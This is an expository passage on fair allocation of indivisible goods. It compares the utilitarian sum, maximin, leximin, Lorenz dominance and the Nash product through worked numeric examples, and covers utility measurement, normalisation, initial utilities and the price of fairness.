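Endriss and colleagues illustrate the criteria with three agents who share two resources, r₁ and r₂. An empty bundle is worth 0 to every agent.

| | r₁ | r₂ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Agent 2 | 4 | 2 | 17 |
| Agent 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 |

Agent 1's utilities are additive. Agent 2 has a strong synergy, valuing the pair at 11 more than the sum of its values for the two resources. Agent 3 values the pair at one less than the sum of its separate values.

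The nine allocations are as follows.

| r₁ to | r₂ to | Utility vector | Ordered vector | Sum | Minimum | Partial sums | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (8, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 8) | 8 | 0 | 0, 0, 8 | yes |
| 1 | 2 | (5, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 5) | 7 | 0 | 0, 2, 7 | yes |
| 1 | 3 | (5, 0, 6) | (0, 5, 6) | 11 | 0 | 0, 5, 11 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | (3, 4, 0) | (0, 3, 4) | 7 | 0 | 0, 3, 7 | yes |
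| 2 | 2 | (0, 17, 0) | (0, 0, 17) | 17 | 0 | 0, 0, 17 | yes |
| 2 | 3 | (0, 4, 6) | (0, 4, 6) | 10 | 0 | 0, 4, 10 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | (3, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 3) | 5 | 0 | 0, 2, 5 | no |
| 3 | 2 | (0, 2, 2) | (0, 2, 2) | 4 | 0 | 0, 2, 4 | no |
| 3 | 3 | (0, 0, 7) | (0, 0, 7) | 7 | 0 | 0, 0, 7 | yes |

### What each criterion selects

Two allocations fail the Pareto test. At (3, 0, 2), agents 1 and 3 each hold the resource the other values more, and swapping would give them utilities of 5 and 6. At (0, 2, 2), agents 2 and 3 could swap and get 4 and 6. The other seven allocations pass. Three of them give both resources to one agent, who would be worse off under any other allocation. In each of the remaining four, two agents have positive utilities, and no other allocation gives both of them at least as much.

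Maximin can't choose among the nine, because two resources can't reach three agents and the minimum is always 0. (The product of the utilities is always 0 for the same reason.)

The sum ranks (0, 17, 0) first with 17, followed by (5, 0, 6) with 11, (0, 4, 6) with 10 and (8, 0, 0) with 8. Three allocations tie at 7, and the two that fail the Pareto test come last.

Every ordered vector starts with 0, so leximin compares the second entries. The highest is 5, so leximin selects (5, 0, 6). From best to worst, the ordered vectors are (0, 5, 6), (0, 4, 6), (0, 3, 4), (0, 2, 5), (0, 2, 3), (0, 2, 2), (0, 0, 17), (0, 0, 8), (0, 0, 7). The utilitarian choice is seventh, below both allocations that fail the Pareto test. In a move from (0, 17, 0) to (0, 2, 2), agent 2 loses 15 units, agent 3 gains 2 and agent 1 stays at 0, yet leximin ranks the second allocation higher.

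The criteria disagree less in the other direction, since the leximin choice has the second-largest sum. Someone with an equal chance of being each agent would expect 17/3, or about 5.7, from (0, 17, 0) and 11/3, or about 3.7, from (5, 0, 6). But they would have a two-in-three chance of getting nothing under the first allocation and a one-in-three chance under the second.

Only (5, 0, 6) and (0, 17, 0) are Lorenz optimal. The partial sums of (5, 0, 6) are 0, 5 and 11. The other seven allocations have second partial sums of at most 4 and totals of at most 10, so (5, 0, 6) dominates them. Neither of the two optimal allocations dominates the other, because (0, 17, 0) has the larger total but a second partial sum of only 0.

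Even without the Pigou–Dalton principle, anyone who accepts the Pareto principle and doesn't care which agent has which utility must choose between the same two allocations, (0, 17, 0) and (5, 0, 6). The Suppes–Sen principle, which *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) states for infinite sequences of utilities, combines the Pareto principle with anonymity. It ranks one utility vector at least as high as another if some reordering of the first is at least as high in every position. Sorted from lowest to highest, (5, 0, 6) becomes (0, 5, 6), which is at least as high in every position as the sorted vectors of five other allocations. The remaining two, (8, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 7), rank below (0, 17, 0) because each gives everything to one agent who gets less from it than agent 2 would.

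### The pair that Endriss and colleagues compare

Endriss and colleagues compare (0, 17, 0) with (5, 2, 0). They correctly note that both are Pareto optimal, that leximin ranks (5, 2, 0) higher, and that neither Lorenz dominates the other. The partial sums, starting from the worst-off agent, are 0, 0, 17 and 0, 2, 7, so the first allocation has the higher total and the second gives the two worst-off agents more combined utility.

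The pair (5, 2, 0) and (0, 17, 0) shows that leximin can prefer an allocation with less than half the total utility of the other. It also shows that leximin compares positions, not particular agents. Leximin prefers (5, 2, 0) because its second-lowest utility is 2, compared with 0 in (0, 17, 0). But the agent with 2 is agent 2, who would have 17 in the other allocation. The agent who gains from the move to (5, 2, 0) is agent 1, who goes from 0 to 5 and ends up best off. A defender of leximin therefore has to justify this ranking by pointing out that two agents have nothing in (0, 17, 0) and only one does in (5, 2, 0), rather than by saying that it helps the agent in second-lowest position.

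The allocation with utilities (5, 2, 0) ranks fourth under leximin, and (5, 0, 6) Lorenz dominates it, so it isn't the egalitarian answer to the example. Agent 2 has r₂ in (5, 2, 0), and giving it to agent 3, who values it at 6 instead of 2, produces (5, 0, 6). This isn't a Pareto improvement, because agent 2 loses 2. However, if agents 2 and 3 exchanged utilities, (5, 2, 0) would become (5, 0, 2), and (5, 0, 6) is a Pareto improvement on that.

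The two allocations in the original comparison also differ in whether any positive weights select them. Weights of 1/2 for agent 2 and 1 for each of the others select (5, 0, 6). No positive weights select (5, 2, 0), because a lottery with a 5/8 chance of (8, 0, 0) and a 3/8 chance of (0, 17, 0) gives expected utilities of 5, about 6.4 and 0, which is better for agent 2 and no worse for anyone else.

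Endriss and colleagues show that (5, 2, 0) isn't Lorenz optimal. If agents 1 and 2 swap resources, the utilities become (3, 4, 0), and the second partial sum rises from 2 to 3. The swap is a Pigou–Dalton transfer because the two agents' combined utility stays at 7 while the gap between them falls from 3 to 1. Agents who accept only Pareto improvements and Pigou–Dalton transfers would stop at (3, 4, 0) and never reach (5, 0, 6), where total utility is four units higher. Every other allocation makes someone worse off than at (3, 4, 0), and no change between two agents narrows their gap without lowering their combined utility.

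### Changing agent 2's value for the pair

The conflict between (0, 17, 0) and (5, 0, 6) depends on how much agent 2 values the pair. Suppose agent 2 values the pair at x and all the other values stay the same. Giving agent 2 everything then produces partial sums of 0, 0 and x, while (5, 0, 6) still has 0, 5 and 11.

| x | Largest sum | Leximin choice | Lorenz optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | (5, 0, 6) | (5, 0, 6) | (5, 0, 6) |
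| 11 | (5, 0, 6) and (0, 11, 0) | (5, 0, 6) | (5, 0, 6) |
| 12 | (0, 12, 0) | (5, 0, 6) | (5, 0, 6) and (0, 12, 0) |
| 17 | (0, 17, 0) | (5, 0, 6) | (5, 0, 6) and (0, 17, 0) |

If x is 11 or less, (5, 0, 6) Lorenz dominates all eight other allocations and is optimal under both the utilitarian and leximin criteria. When x is exactly 11, (5, 0, 6) and (0, 11, 0) have the same sum, so a utilitarian is indifferent between them. The Pigou–Dalton principle favours (5, 0, 6), because transferring 5 units from agent 2 to agent 1 turns (0, 11, 0) into (5, 6, 0), which has the same ordered vector as (5, 0, 6). When x is above 11, neither (5, 0, 6) nor (0, x, 0) Lorenz dominates the other, and the two criteria disagree again.

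The Pareto test doesn't help find this threshold. Giving agent 2 everything is Pareto optimal whenever x is above 4, because every other allocation gives agent 2 at most 4.

The threshold is 11 because giving the resources to different agents can produce 5 + 6 = 11. Bob and Mary's example produces a tie because splitting the glass and wine can yield 12 + 5 = 17, which is also what the pair is worth to Mary. In the counterexample where (6, 6, 0) dominates (0, 0, 10), leaving both resources with agent 3 would also be Lorenz optimal if agent 3 valued the pair at more than 12.

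Leximin selects (5, 0, 6) however large x becomes, even if agent 2 values the pair at 1,000. Less extreme ways of favouring the worse-off give agent 2 the pair once x is large enough. For example, if we add the square roots of the utilities, (5, 0, 6) scores about 4.69 and (0, 17, 0) about 4.12. Giving agent 2 the pair would score higher only if x exceeded about 22. Someone who thinks the split is right at x = 17 therefore doesn't have to accept leximin, since a moderate priority for the worse-off also selects the split.

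*Shapley-Based Core-Selecting Payment Rules* (2021) describes a similar conflict in auctions, the "local-local-global" setting, where two local bidders each want a different good and a global bidder wants both. An auction that maximises total value gives both goods to the global bidder if that bidder values the pair more than the local bidders value their goods combined. Agents 1 and 3, with values of 5 and 6, are like the local bidders, and agent 2 is like the global bidder.

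In an auction, the payments normally go to the seller. If agent 2 could pay the other agents instead, the conflict would disappear, as in the two-good example. Agent 2 could take both resources, pay 5 units to agent 1 and 6 to agent 3, and keep 6. This would be a Pareto improvement on (5, 0, 6). When x is 11, agent 2 would have nothing left after these payments.

### What the synergy contributes

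Without the synergy, the pair would be worth 4 + 2 = 6 to agent 2, and both criteria would give each resource to the agent who values it most, here agents 1 and 3. No other allocation would produce more value from either resource, and giving both to one agent would leave an additional agent with nothing without raising the total. The same holds for any number of agents with additive utilities over two resources, provided that different agents value each resource most.

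Agent 2's synergy breaks this argument because the total no longer depends on each resource separately. If the synergy is large enough, agent 2 is the best recipient of the pair even though it is not the best recipient of either resource alone. The criteria conflict only when the pair is worth over 5 more to agent 2 than its parts, where 5 is the difference between 11 and 6. At x = 9, the extra value is 3, so the criteria still agree.

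The criteria can agree even under complete synergy, where single goods are worthless. *Fair Allocation with Dichotomous Preferences over Item Complements* (Pyne, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two agents and four items. Agent A gets one unit from items 1 and 2 together and another from items 3 and 4 together. Agent B gets one unit from items 1 and 3 together and another from items 2 and 4 together. Each pair that A wants includes one item from each of B's pairs, so if A gets anything of value, B gets nothing. The only Pareto optimal allocations give all four items to one agent, with utilities (2, 0) or (0, 2). The sum, leximin and Lorenz dominance all rank these two equally and above the rest. They agree despite the large inequality because no allocation gives both agents positive utility.

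The sum and leximin also agree when each agent's utility is either 1 (satisfied) or 0 (not satisfied), a case Endriss sets as an exercise. Sorted from lowest to highest, the utilities are always zeros followed by ones, so both criteria rank allocations by the number of satisfied agents. An agent may need several goods together to be satisfied, but its gain can never outweigh the gains of two others.

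Conflicts can also arise without synergy, as the two-good example shows. Here, one arises if all utilities are additive and agent 1's value for r₂ rises from 3 to 7. Agent 1 then values each resource more than the other agents do, which gives it the same advantage that agent 2 had from the synergy. The pair is worth 12 to agent 1, so the sum selects (12, 0, 0), while leximin still selects (5, 0, 6), which has a total of 11. The partial sums are 0, 0, 12 and 0, 5, 11, so neither allocation dominates the other.

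Even without synergy, the utilitarian and leximin criteria can conflict for some sets of agents and goods. Stronger assumptions rule this out. In *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations*, Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2020) assume that each additional good adds either 0 or 1 to an agent's utility, and that it never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one contained in it. Their example is art students who want as many shifts as possible as museum guides but can't work certain combinations. They prove that, under these assumptions, some allocation always has partial sums at least as high as those of every other allocation, so it is best by both criteria.

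The second assumption excludes synergies, and the result fails without it. Suppose two agents share four identical goods, and for each agent the first good is worth nothing and every further one adds 1. Giving all four to one agent yields (3, 0), while giving two to each yields (1, 1). The first allocation has the higher sum, but leximin selects the second. The result also fails without the first assumption. Additive utilities satisfy the second assumption, yet the sum and leximin disagreed again when agent 1's values were 5 and 7.

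## Does the choice depend on how utility is measured?

The examples so far treat a unit of utility as worth the same whoever receives it. But an agent's preferences don't determine the size of its unit. If we tripled all of agent 2's utilities in the two-good example, agent 2 would still rank every bundle and lottery as before. Yet the allocation with the largest sum would change, because agent 2's gains would count for three times as much.

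### Changing one agent's unit

If we multiply agent 2's utilities by a positive number c, the four vectors become (13, 0), (9, c), (4, 4c) and (0, 5c). The table shows which vector is best under each of three criteria as c grows. The third criterion, the Nash product, is the product of the agents' utilities.

| c | Utility vectors | Largest sum | Largest minimum | Largest product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
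| 1 | (13, 0), (9, 1), (4, 4), (0, 5) | (13, 0) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| 3 | (13, 0), (9, 3), (4, 12), (0, 15) | (4, 12) | (4, 12) | (4, 12) |
| 5 | (13, 0), (9, 5), (4, 20), (0, 25) | (0, 25) | (9, 5) | (4, 20) |

Multiplying agent 2's utilities by c has the same effect on the sum as giving agent 2 a weight of c, so the allocation with the largest sum changes at c = 9/4 and c = 4, the same thresholds as for w. A utilitarian who chooses a unit of utility for each agent therefore also chooses how much each agent counts.

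Maximin gives a to agent 2 when c is below 4 and to agent 1 when c is above 4. At exactly 4, both splits have a minimum of 4. Raising c therefore eventually makes agent 2 lose good a under maximin, whereas maximizing the sum gives agent 2 more goods. This happens because agent 2's larger utilities add more to the sum, but under maximin they mean that agent 2 is already treated as well off.

Rescaling multiplies every product by c, which does not change their order. The products become 0, 9c, 16c and 0, so the third allocation always comes first.

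### Changing one agent's zero

Suppose instead that agent 2 has 5 more units of utility in every allocation, perhaps because it already owns something else.

| Agent 1 receives | Agent 2 receives | Utility vector | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | nothing | (13, 5) | 18 | 5 | 65 |
| a | b | (9, 6) | 15 | 6 | 54 |
| b | a | (4, 9) | 13 | 4 | 36 |
| nothing | a and b | (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 0 |

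Every sum rises by 5, so the first allocation still has the highest sum. Maximin now selects (9, 6) and the Nash product selects (13, 5), although both rules previously gave *a* to agent 2.

Adding the same amount to everyone's utility can change which allocation has the highest Nash product. Adding 5 to both agents' original utilities gives products of 90, 84, 81 and 50, so the product is again highest when agent 1 gets everything. Maximin still gives a to agent 2 and b to agent 1, because the addition doesn't change who is worse off.

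The next table lists what each criterion needs, and which changes to the numbers never affect its ranking.

| Criterion | What the numbers must tell us | Changes that never matter |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | each agent's own ranking | any increasing change to each agent's numbers separately |
| Sum | comparable differences | a separate shift for each agent, and one rescaling for all |
| Maximin and leximin | comparable levels | any increasing change applied to everyone alike |
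| Lorenz dominance | comparable levels and differences | one shift and one rescaling for all |
| Nash product | ratios of each agent's own utilities, from a fixed zero | a separate rescaling for each agent |

### From measurement to a criterion

We can also read the table in reverse. If we first decide which changes to the utilities shouldn't affect the ranking, very few criteria remain. A ranking is zero independent if adding a separate constant to each agent's utilities never changes it, and scale independent if multiplying each agent's utilities by a separate positive number never changes it.

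D'Aspremont and Gevers proved in 1977 that the sum is the only criterion that satisfies strong Pareto and anonymity, ranks two allocations using only the utilities in those two, and keeps the same ranking when each person's utility is shifted separately and all utilities are rescaled by a common factor. Endriss gives a version that follows Moulin's 1988 book. Among rankings that are anonymous, separable, respect unanimous preferences and satisfy the weak Pigou–Dalton principle, only the sum is zero independent (unaffected by separate shifts), under mild technical assumptions. Similarly, if all utilities are positive, only the Nash product is scale independent (unaffected by separate rescalings). d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, characterise the Nash product by scale independence, anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity, which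 rules out sudden jumps in the ranking. They derive this from the result for the sum by taking logarithms, which turn products into sums and rescalings into shifts.

We can see how the two conditions work by comparing (9, 1) with (4, 4).

- **Zero independence:** Subtracting 3 from agent 1's utility turns (4, 4) and (7, 1) into (1, 4) and (4, 1), which tie by anonymity. So (4, 4) ties with (7, 1). By strong Pareto, (9, 1) is better than (7, 1), so it is better than (4, 4).
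- **Scale independence:** Dividing agent 1's utility by 4 turns (4, 4) and (16, 1) into the same pair, (1, 4) and (4, 1). So (4, 4) ties with (16, 1). By strong Pareto, (16, 1) is better than (9, 1), so (4, 4) is better than (9, 1).

The first argument works for any two agents' utilities x and y, because (x, y) ties with (x + y − 1, 1). In the second, (x, y) ties with (xy, 1) when both utilities are positive. With more agents, we can repeat the step until only one agent's utility can differ from 1, and strong Pareto then ranks the allocations by that utility.

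The two arguments reach opposite conclusions, so no anonymous ranking that satisfies strong Pareto can be both zero independent and scale independent. This result is close to Arrow's theorem. According to d'Aspremont and Gevers, if we rule out all comparisons between agents but keep strong Pareto and the requirement that the ranking of two allocations depend only on those two, only a dictatorship is left. In the two-good example, a dictatorship selects (13, 0) or (0, 5), depending on who the dictator is.

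They also show that a shared zero doesn't help if its position is arbitrary and each agent keeps its own unit. For example, suppose we double agent 2's utilities, add 2 to everyone's, and then halve agent 2's. Each step is permitted, but together they raise agent 1's utilities by 2 and agent 2's by 1. The Nash product avoids this problem only by treating zero as fixed.

Nash's 1950 solution to the bargaining problem chooses the allocation with the largest product of the agents' gains over a status quo, which is what they would have if they failed to agree. When agents divide goods, the obvious status quo is that nobody has any. If agent 2's extra 5 units are also part of the status quo, subtracting it removes them, and (4, 4) again has the largest product. The choice doesn't depend on the units or zeros of the agents' utility scales, and it isn't a dictatorship. The theorem doesn't rule this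 out because the ranking of two allocations also depends on a third outcome, the status quo.

These theorems give an egalitarian little reason to adopt the sum. Zero independence rules out asking who is worse off, so the condition already builds in the sum's indifference to inequality, as d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge. Leximin's characterisation rests on a similar restriction, since it lets us compare utility levels but not how much anyone gains or loses. D'Aspremont and Gevers think that once we allow any comparisons, it is natural to assume that both levels and differences are comparable.

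That assumption allows more criteria, but still not many. A theorem of Deschamps and Gevers, which d'Aspremont and Gevers restate, applies when there are three or more agents and only the common zero and common unit are arbitrary. Strong Pareto, separability and a mild symmetry condition then leave only leximin, leximax and weighted sums, apart from how the weighted sums break ties. A moderate priority for the worse-off, such as adding square roots, is ruled out because its ranking depends on where zero is. In the two-good example, the square roots add up to 4 at both (9, 1) and (4, 4), which tie for first. If we add 5 to everyone's utility before taking the roots, giving everything to agent 1 comes first, with about 6.5. So someone who wants such a compromise has to defend a particular zero or give up one of the other conditions.

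### Giving everyone the same total

A common way to choose the units is to normalise, scaling each agent's utilities so that everyone values the whole set of goods equally. If we set that value to 100, agent 1 values a at about 69 and b at about 31, while agent 2 values them at 80 and 20. The four vectors are (100, 0), (69, 20), (31, 80) and (0, 100), with sums of 100, 89, 111 and 100. Giving a to agent 2 and b to agent 1 now has both the largest sum and the largest minimum. Normalising has the same effect as multiplying agent 2's original utilities by 13/5, which lies between 9/4 and 4.

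This agreement always occurs with two agents, two goods and additive utilities. Leximin and Lorenz dominance select the same allocation too.

To prove this, let the whole set be worth 1 to each agent. Agent 1 values a at p and b at 1 − p, and agent 2 values a at q and b at 1 − q. We can number the agents so that p is at least q, which means agent 2 values b at least as much as agent 1 does.

| Agent 1 receives | Agent 2 receives | Utility vector | Sum |
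|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | nothing | (1, 0) | 1 |
| a | b | (p, 1 − q) | 1 + (p − q) |
| b | a | (1 − p, q) | 1 − (p − q) |
| nothing | a and b | (0, 1) | 1 |

The second allocation has the largest sum because p − q is never negative. It also has the largest minimum, since swapping the goods can't raise the minimum, as shown earlier, and giving both to one agent makes it 0. With two agents, these two facts imply that the second allocation Lorenz dominates every other allocation that doesn't have the same ordered vector, so leximin can't rank any of them above it. If p equals q, the two splits have the same ordered vector and tie by all four criteria.

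The criteria agree only on the best allocation. In the normalised example, leximin ranks (69, 20) second, while the sum ranks it last.

The proof also depends on utilities being additive. If two agents each value either good alone at 0.3 and the pair at 1, giving both goods to one agent produces a sum of 1 and a minimum of 0, while splitting them produces a sum of 0.6 and a minimum of 0.3. With additive utilities, a conflict between the largest sum and the largest minimum requires a third good. If two agents value three goods at 5, 4, 1 and 5, 1, 4, each values the whole set at 10, but the utilities (9, 4) have a larger sum and a lower minimum than (5, 5).

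### Is normalising justified?

Relative utilitarianism scales each person's utilities from 0 at their worst outcome to 1 at their best, then adds them. D'Aspremont and Gevers point out that it has the advantage of treating two people with the same preferences over lotteries alike, whereas the ordinary sum may favour one of them merely because someone wrote down larger numbers for that person. The scaling also prevents an agent from gaining by multiplying all its reported values by ten.

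Arrow objected that adding an outcome everyone considers worst can change which outcome ranks first, because it changes everyone's utility scale. D'Aspremont and Gevers reply that this matters less if each person has a worst imaginable outcome that is always among the options. When agents divide goods, the empty bundle is such an outcome.

The top of the scale can still change when a good is added, though. Suppose we add a third good to the two-good example, worth 8 to agent 2 and nothing to agent 1. Both agents now value the whole set at 13, so normalising changes nothing, and the largest sum gives a and b to agent 1 and the new good to agent 2. Without the new good, normalising gave a to agent 2, yet neither agent's value for a has changed. An egalitarian might welcome the new allocation because agent 2 now has something else, but that is no reason for a utilitarian who thinks a should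 go to whoever benefits more from it.

A deeper problem is that the agents' true totals may differ. If the utilities in the two-good example were hours of pain relief, agent 1 could get 13 hours from the two goods and agent 2 only 5. Normalising would count each of agent 2's hours as 2.6 of agent 1's, which discards the information a utilitarian wants about how much relief each agent would get. The case for normalising is much stronger when the numbers have no common unit, as when each agent spreads 100 points over the goods. Equal totals then give the agents equal influence, without implying that they would enjoy the whole set equally.

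### Scores from rankings

Sometimes we know only how each agent ranks the goods. In *Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, Brams, Edelman and Fishburn (2003) replace utilities with equally spaced scores, so that with three goods an agent's favourite could score 3, the next 2 and the last 1. They study "maxsum", which maximises the agents' total score, and "equimax", which applies leximin to the scores. Each agent's scores for all the goods add up to the same number, so they are already normalised.

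Brams, Edelman and Fishburn still find conflicts among their criteria of fair division, and maxsum and equimax can conflict with only three goods. Suppose agent 1 ranks the goods x, y, z and agent 2 ranks them x, z, y. Maxsum gives y to agent 1, z to agent 2 and x to either, for scores of (5, 2) or (2, 5) and a total of 7. Equimax gives x to one agent and the other two goods to the other, for scores of (3, 3) and a total of 6.

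Equal spacing can also misrepresent how much the agents want each good. Suppose agent 1's actual values for x, y and z are 9, 4 and 1, and agent 2's are 5, 1 and 4. If one agent gets x and the other gets y and z, the scores are (3, 3) whichever agent gets x, so equimax ranks the two allocations equally. But the utilities are (9, 5) if agent 1 gets x and (5, 5) if agent 2 does, so equimax may select the second allocation even though the first Pareto dominates it. In the two-good example, both agents rank a first, so every allocation has a total score of 3 and maxsum ranks them all equally.

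Scoring whole outcomes by rank has a different problem, which d'Aspremont and Gevers show for the Borda count. This voting method gives each outcome a point for every outcome a voter ranks below it. Three selfish people share a cake, with the first getting less than a third and the other two splitting the rest evenly. If the first person's possible shares are 30, 20 and 10 per cent, that person gives them 2, 1 and 0 points, while the others each give them 0, 1 and 2. The totals are 2, 3 and 4, so the division that leaves the poorest person with least comes first. D'Aspremont and Gevers suggest that relative utilitarianism does better here, but whether it does depends on the range of outcomes used for scaling. If we scale each person's utility from 0 to 1 over just these three divisions, the 10 per cent division still beats the 30 per cent one, by 2 to 1. If we scale from no cake to a whole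 cake and utility is the square root of the share, the 30 per cent division comes first.

### Agents who start with unequal utilities

Agent 2's extra 5 units also raise the question of whether a division should depend on what agents already have. Endriss (2019), in *Axiomatics of Fair Allocation*, motivates zero independence by suggesting that when agents start with very different utilities, it may be more meaningful to compare their gains and losses than their absolute levels. Moulin, in a 2003 textbook, describes a "microwelfarist" view that separates the problem at hand from the rest of an agent's characteristics. On this view, we can measure what an agent gets from a and b without knowing what else it has.

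Boehmer and Kreisel (2026), in *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities*, start from the same inequalities and draw the opposite conclusion. They want a division to bring the agents' final outcomes closer together, so they add each agent's initial utility to the value of its bundle. One of their examples is ARMMAN, an Indian organisation that runs mobile health programmes for new mothers. It can make only a limited number of calls each week and wants to prioritise mothers who started out less engaged.

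Counting initial utilities can greatly change which allocation an egalitarian chooses. If agent 2 starts 5 units ahead, maximin gives good a to agent 1 and the other good to agent 2. If agent 1 starts 5 units ahead, the utility vectors are (18, 0), (14, 1), (9, 4) and (5, 5), and maximin gives both goods to agent 2. Maximizing the sum gives both goods to agent 1 in either case.

Boehmer and Kreisel focus on envy. Without initial utilities, we can always divide the goods so that removing one good from another agent's bundle would eliminate any given agent's envy of that agent. They adapt this test by adding each agent's initial utility to the value of its bundle, and find that sometimes no allocation passes. In their example, two agents share four identical goods. The poorer agent starts with a utility of 1 and values each good at 3, while the richer starts with 10 and values each good at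 10.

- If the richer agent gets two or more goods, the poorer has at most 1 + 6 = 7. Even after removing one good, it values the richer agent's position at 10 + 3 = 13 or more.
- If the richer agent gets one good or none, it has at most 20. Even after removing one good, it values the poorer agent's position at 1 + 20 = 21 or more.

Leximin still selects an allocation here, giving three goods to the poorer agent and one to the richer, for final utilities of 10 and 20. The envy test fails because each agent judges the other's goods by its own values, and the richer agent values the three goods at 30, while the poorer agent gets only 9 from them. Leximin instead accepts each agent's utility from its own goods as given, which requires comparing the agents' utility levels. The envy test requires less comparison, but Boehmer and Kreisel still have to assume that initial utilities are known and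 comparable.

They propose a weaker test that at least one allocation always passes, and a picking procedure that finds such an allocation. At first, only the agents with the lowest initial utility take turns picking. Each other agent joins once everyone already picking has reached that agent's initial utility. In the two-good example, if agent 2 starts at 5, agent 1 picks a first and reaches 9. Agent 2 then joins, with only b left.

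## How far apart can the choices be?

With two goods and normalised additive utilities, the same allocation has the largest total utility and the highest minimum utility. With three goods, these can be different allocations, as they are for the agents who value the goods at 5, 4, 1 and 5, 1, 4. Those agents have eight possible allocations.

| Agent 1 receives | Agent 2 receives | Utility vector | Sum | Lowest utility |
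|---|---|---|---|---|
| goods 1, 2 and 3 | nothing | (10, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| goods 1 and 2 | good 3 | (9, 4) | 13 | 4 |
| goods 1 and 3 | good 2 | (6, 1) | 7 | 1 |
| good 1 | goods 2 and 3 | (5, 5) | 10 | 5 |
| goods 2 and 3 | good 1 | (5, 5) | 10 | 5 |
| good 2 | goods 1 and 3 | (4, 9) | 13 | 4 |
| good 3 | goods 1 and 2 | (1, 6) | 7 | 1 |
| nothing | goods 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 10) | 10 | 0 |

The total utility is largest when agent 1 gets good 2 and agent 2 gets good 3. Good 1 can go to either agent, since both value it at 5, so the utilitarian choice is (9, 4) or (4, 9). The egalitarian choice is (5, 5), where one agent gets good 1 and the other gets the other two goods. This raises the lowest utility from 4 to 5 and lowers the total from 13 to 10.

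### The price of fairness

The price of a criterion in an example is the largest total available divided by the largest total among the allocations that meet the criterion. Here the price of maximin is 13/10, or 1.3. The overall price for a given number of agents is the smallest number that no example's price exceeds. Bei and colleagues credit two groups with introducing the idea independently, and add a "strong price", which divides by the smallest total among the allocations that meet the criterion. The strong price matters to someone who knows which criterion a procedure follows but can't choose among the allocations that criterion permits.

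These ratios are bounded only if utilities are normalised. In an earlier example, maximin chose (0.01, 1) over (0, 100), which reduced total utility by a factor of about 99, and more extreme values would make that factor arbitrarily large. So from here on, the whole set of goods is worth the same to every agent unless stated otherwise. The ratio also depends on where zero utility is set. If both agents in the three-good example started with 10 more units of utility, the totals would be 33 and 30, and the ratio would fall to 1.1 even though the goods are the same.

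### Two agents lose at most a third

Bei and colleagues prove that for two agents with additive utilities, the price of maximin and the price of leximin are both exactly 3/2. Maximizing the smaller utility therefore never reduces the two agents' total utility by more than a third of its maximum.

To see why, let the whole set be worth 1 to each agent, and let x be the largest minimum that any allocation achieves.

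- No allocation has a total above 1 + x, because the worse-off agent has at most x and the other has at most 1.
- Every maximin allocation has a total of at least 1. Suppose its utilities are x and y, with y at least x. If the agents swapped bundles, they would have 1 − x and 1 − y, and the lower of these is 1 − y. Since no allocation has a minimum above x, 1 − y is at most x, so x + y is at least 1.
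- Every maximin allocation also has a total of at least 2x, because both agents have at least x.

If x is at most 1/2, the price is at most (1 + x)/1, which is at most 3/2. If x is above 1/2, the price is at most (1 + x)/(2x), which is less than 3/2. Every leximin allocation is also a maximin allocation, so the same limit applies to leximin.

Examples can bring the ratio as close to 3/2 as we like. If one agent values the three goods at 50, 49 and 1 and the other values them at 50, 1 and 49, the largest total is 99 + 49 = 148. The best minimum requires (50, 50), which totals 100, so the ratio is 1.48. With values of 500, 499, 1 and 500, 1, 499, the ratio rises to 1.498, but it never reaches 3/2. With values of 50, 50, 0 and 50, 0, 50, the allocation (100, 50) has both the largest total and the best minimum, so leximin selects it. Maximin also permits (50, 50) in this case, so its strong price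 does reach 3/2.

### The loss grows with the number of agents

The four-agent example exceeds this limit, since leximin reduces the total from 29 to 13, a factor of about 2.2. The same pattern extends to n agents. Agent 1 values only good 1, at 10, and each later agent values the previous agent's good at 9 and its own at 1. The largest total is 10 + 9(n − 2) + 1 = 9n − 7. The only allocation that gives every agent a positive value assigns each agent its own good, for a total of n + 9. With ten agents, the totals are 83 and 19.

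The ratio (9n − 7)/(n + 9) stays below 9 however many agents we add. It can grow without limit only if the values also become more lopsided. If the whole set is worth 1 and we replace 9 and 1 with 1 − ε and ε, the largest total is n − 1 − (n − 3)ε and the leximin total is 1 + (n − 1)ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, the ratio approaches n − 1.

The ratio of the largest total utility to the total under leximin can't exceed n, the number of agents. No agent's utility can exceed 1, so the largest total is at most n, and Bei and colleagues show that every leximin allocation has a total of at least 1. If one had a total below 1, the holders' values for the n bundles would add up to less than 1. Each agent's own values for those bundles add up to 1, so every agent would value some bundle more than its current holder does. We can draw an arrow from each agent to the holder of such a bundle. Since every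 agent has an outgoing arrow, following the arrows eventually leads around a loop. If each agent in the loop takes the bundle its arrow points to, every bundle that moves goes to someone who values it more. This improves the ordered utility vector, so the original allocation wasn't leximin.

This exchange need not be a Pareto improvement, since an agent in the loop may value its new bundle less than its old one. The argument works because the leximin ranking does not depend on which agent has which utility.

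The price of leximin for n agents therefore lies between n − 1 and n. The price of maximin has the same bounds, because the argument also applies to the maximin allocation with the largest total. But maximin may also permit much worse allocations. In the example where three agents couldn't all have a good they wanted, every allocation had a minimum of 0, so maximin permitted a total of 0 although 2 was available. Maximin's strong price is infinite for three or more agents. Leximin avoids this problem because all the allocations it ranks first have the same total.

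### How little Pareto optimality guarantees

The price of Pareto optimality is 1, because an allocation with the largest total is always Pareto optimal. The strong price, which is the worst-case ratio of the largest total to the smallest Pareto optimal total, is 3 for two agents. Suppose agent 1 values two goods at 51 and 49, and agent 2 values them at 99 and 1. Giving good 1 to agent 1 and good 2 to agent 2 yields (51, 1), with a total of 52. Swapping the goods would yield (49, 99), with a total of 148, but agent 1 would lose 2 units, so (51, 1) is Pareto optimal. The ratio of the two totals approaches 3 as agent 1's values approach 50 and 50 and agent 2's approach 100 and 0.

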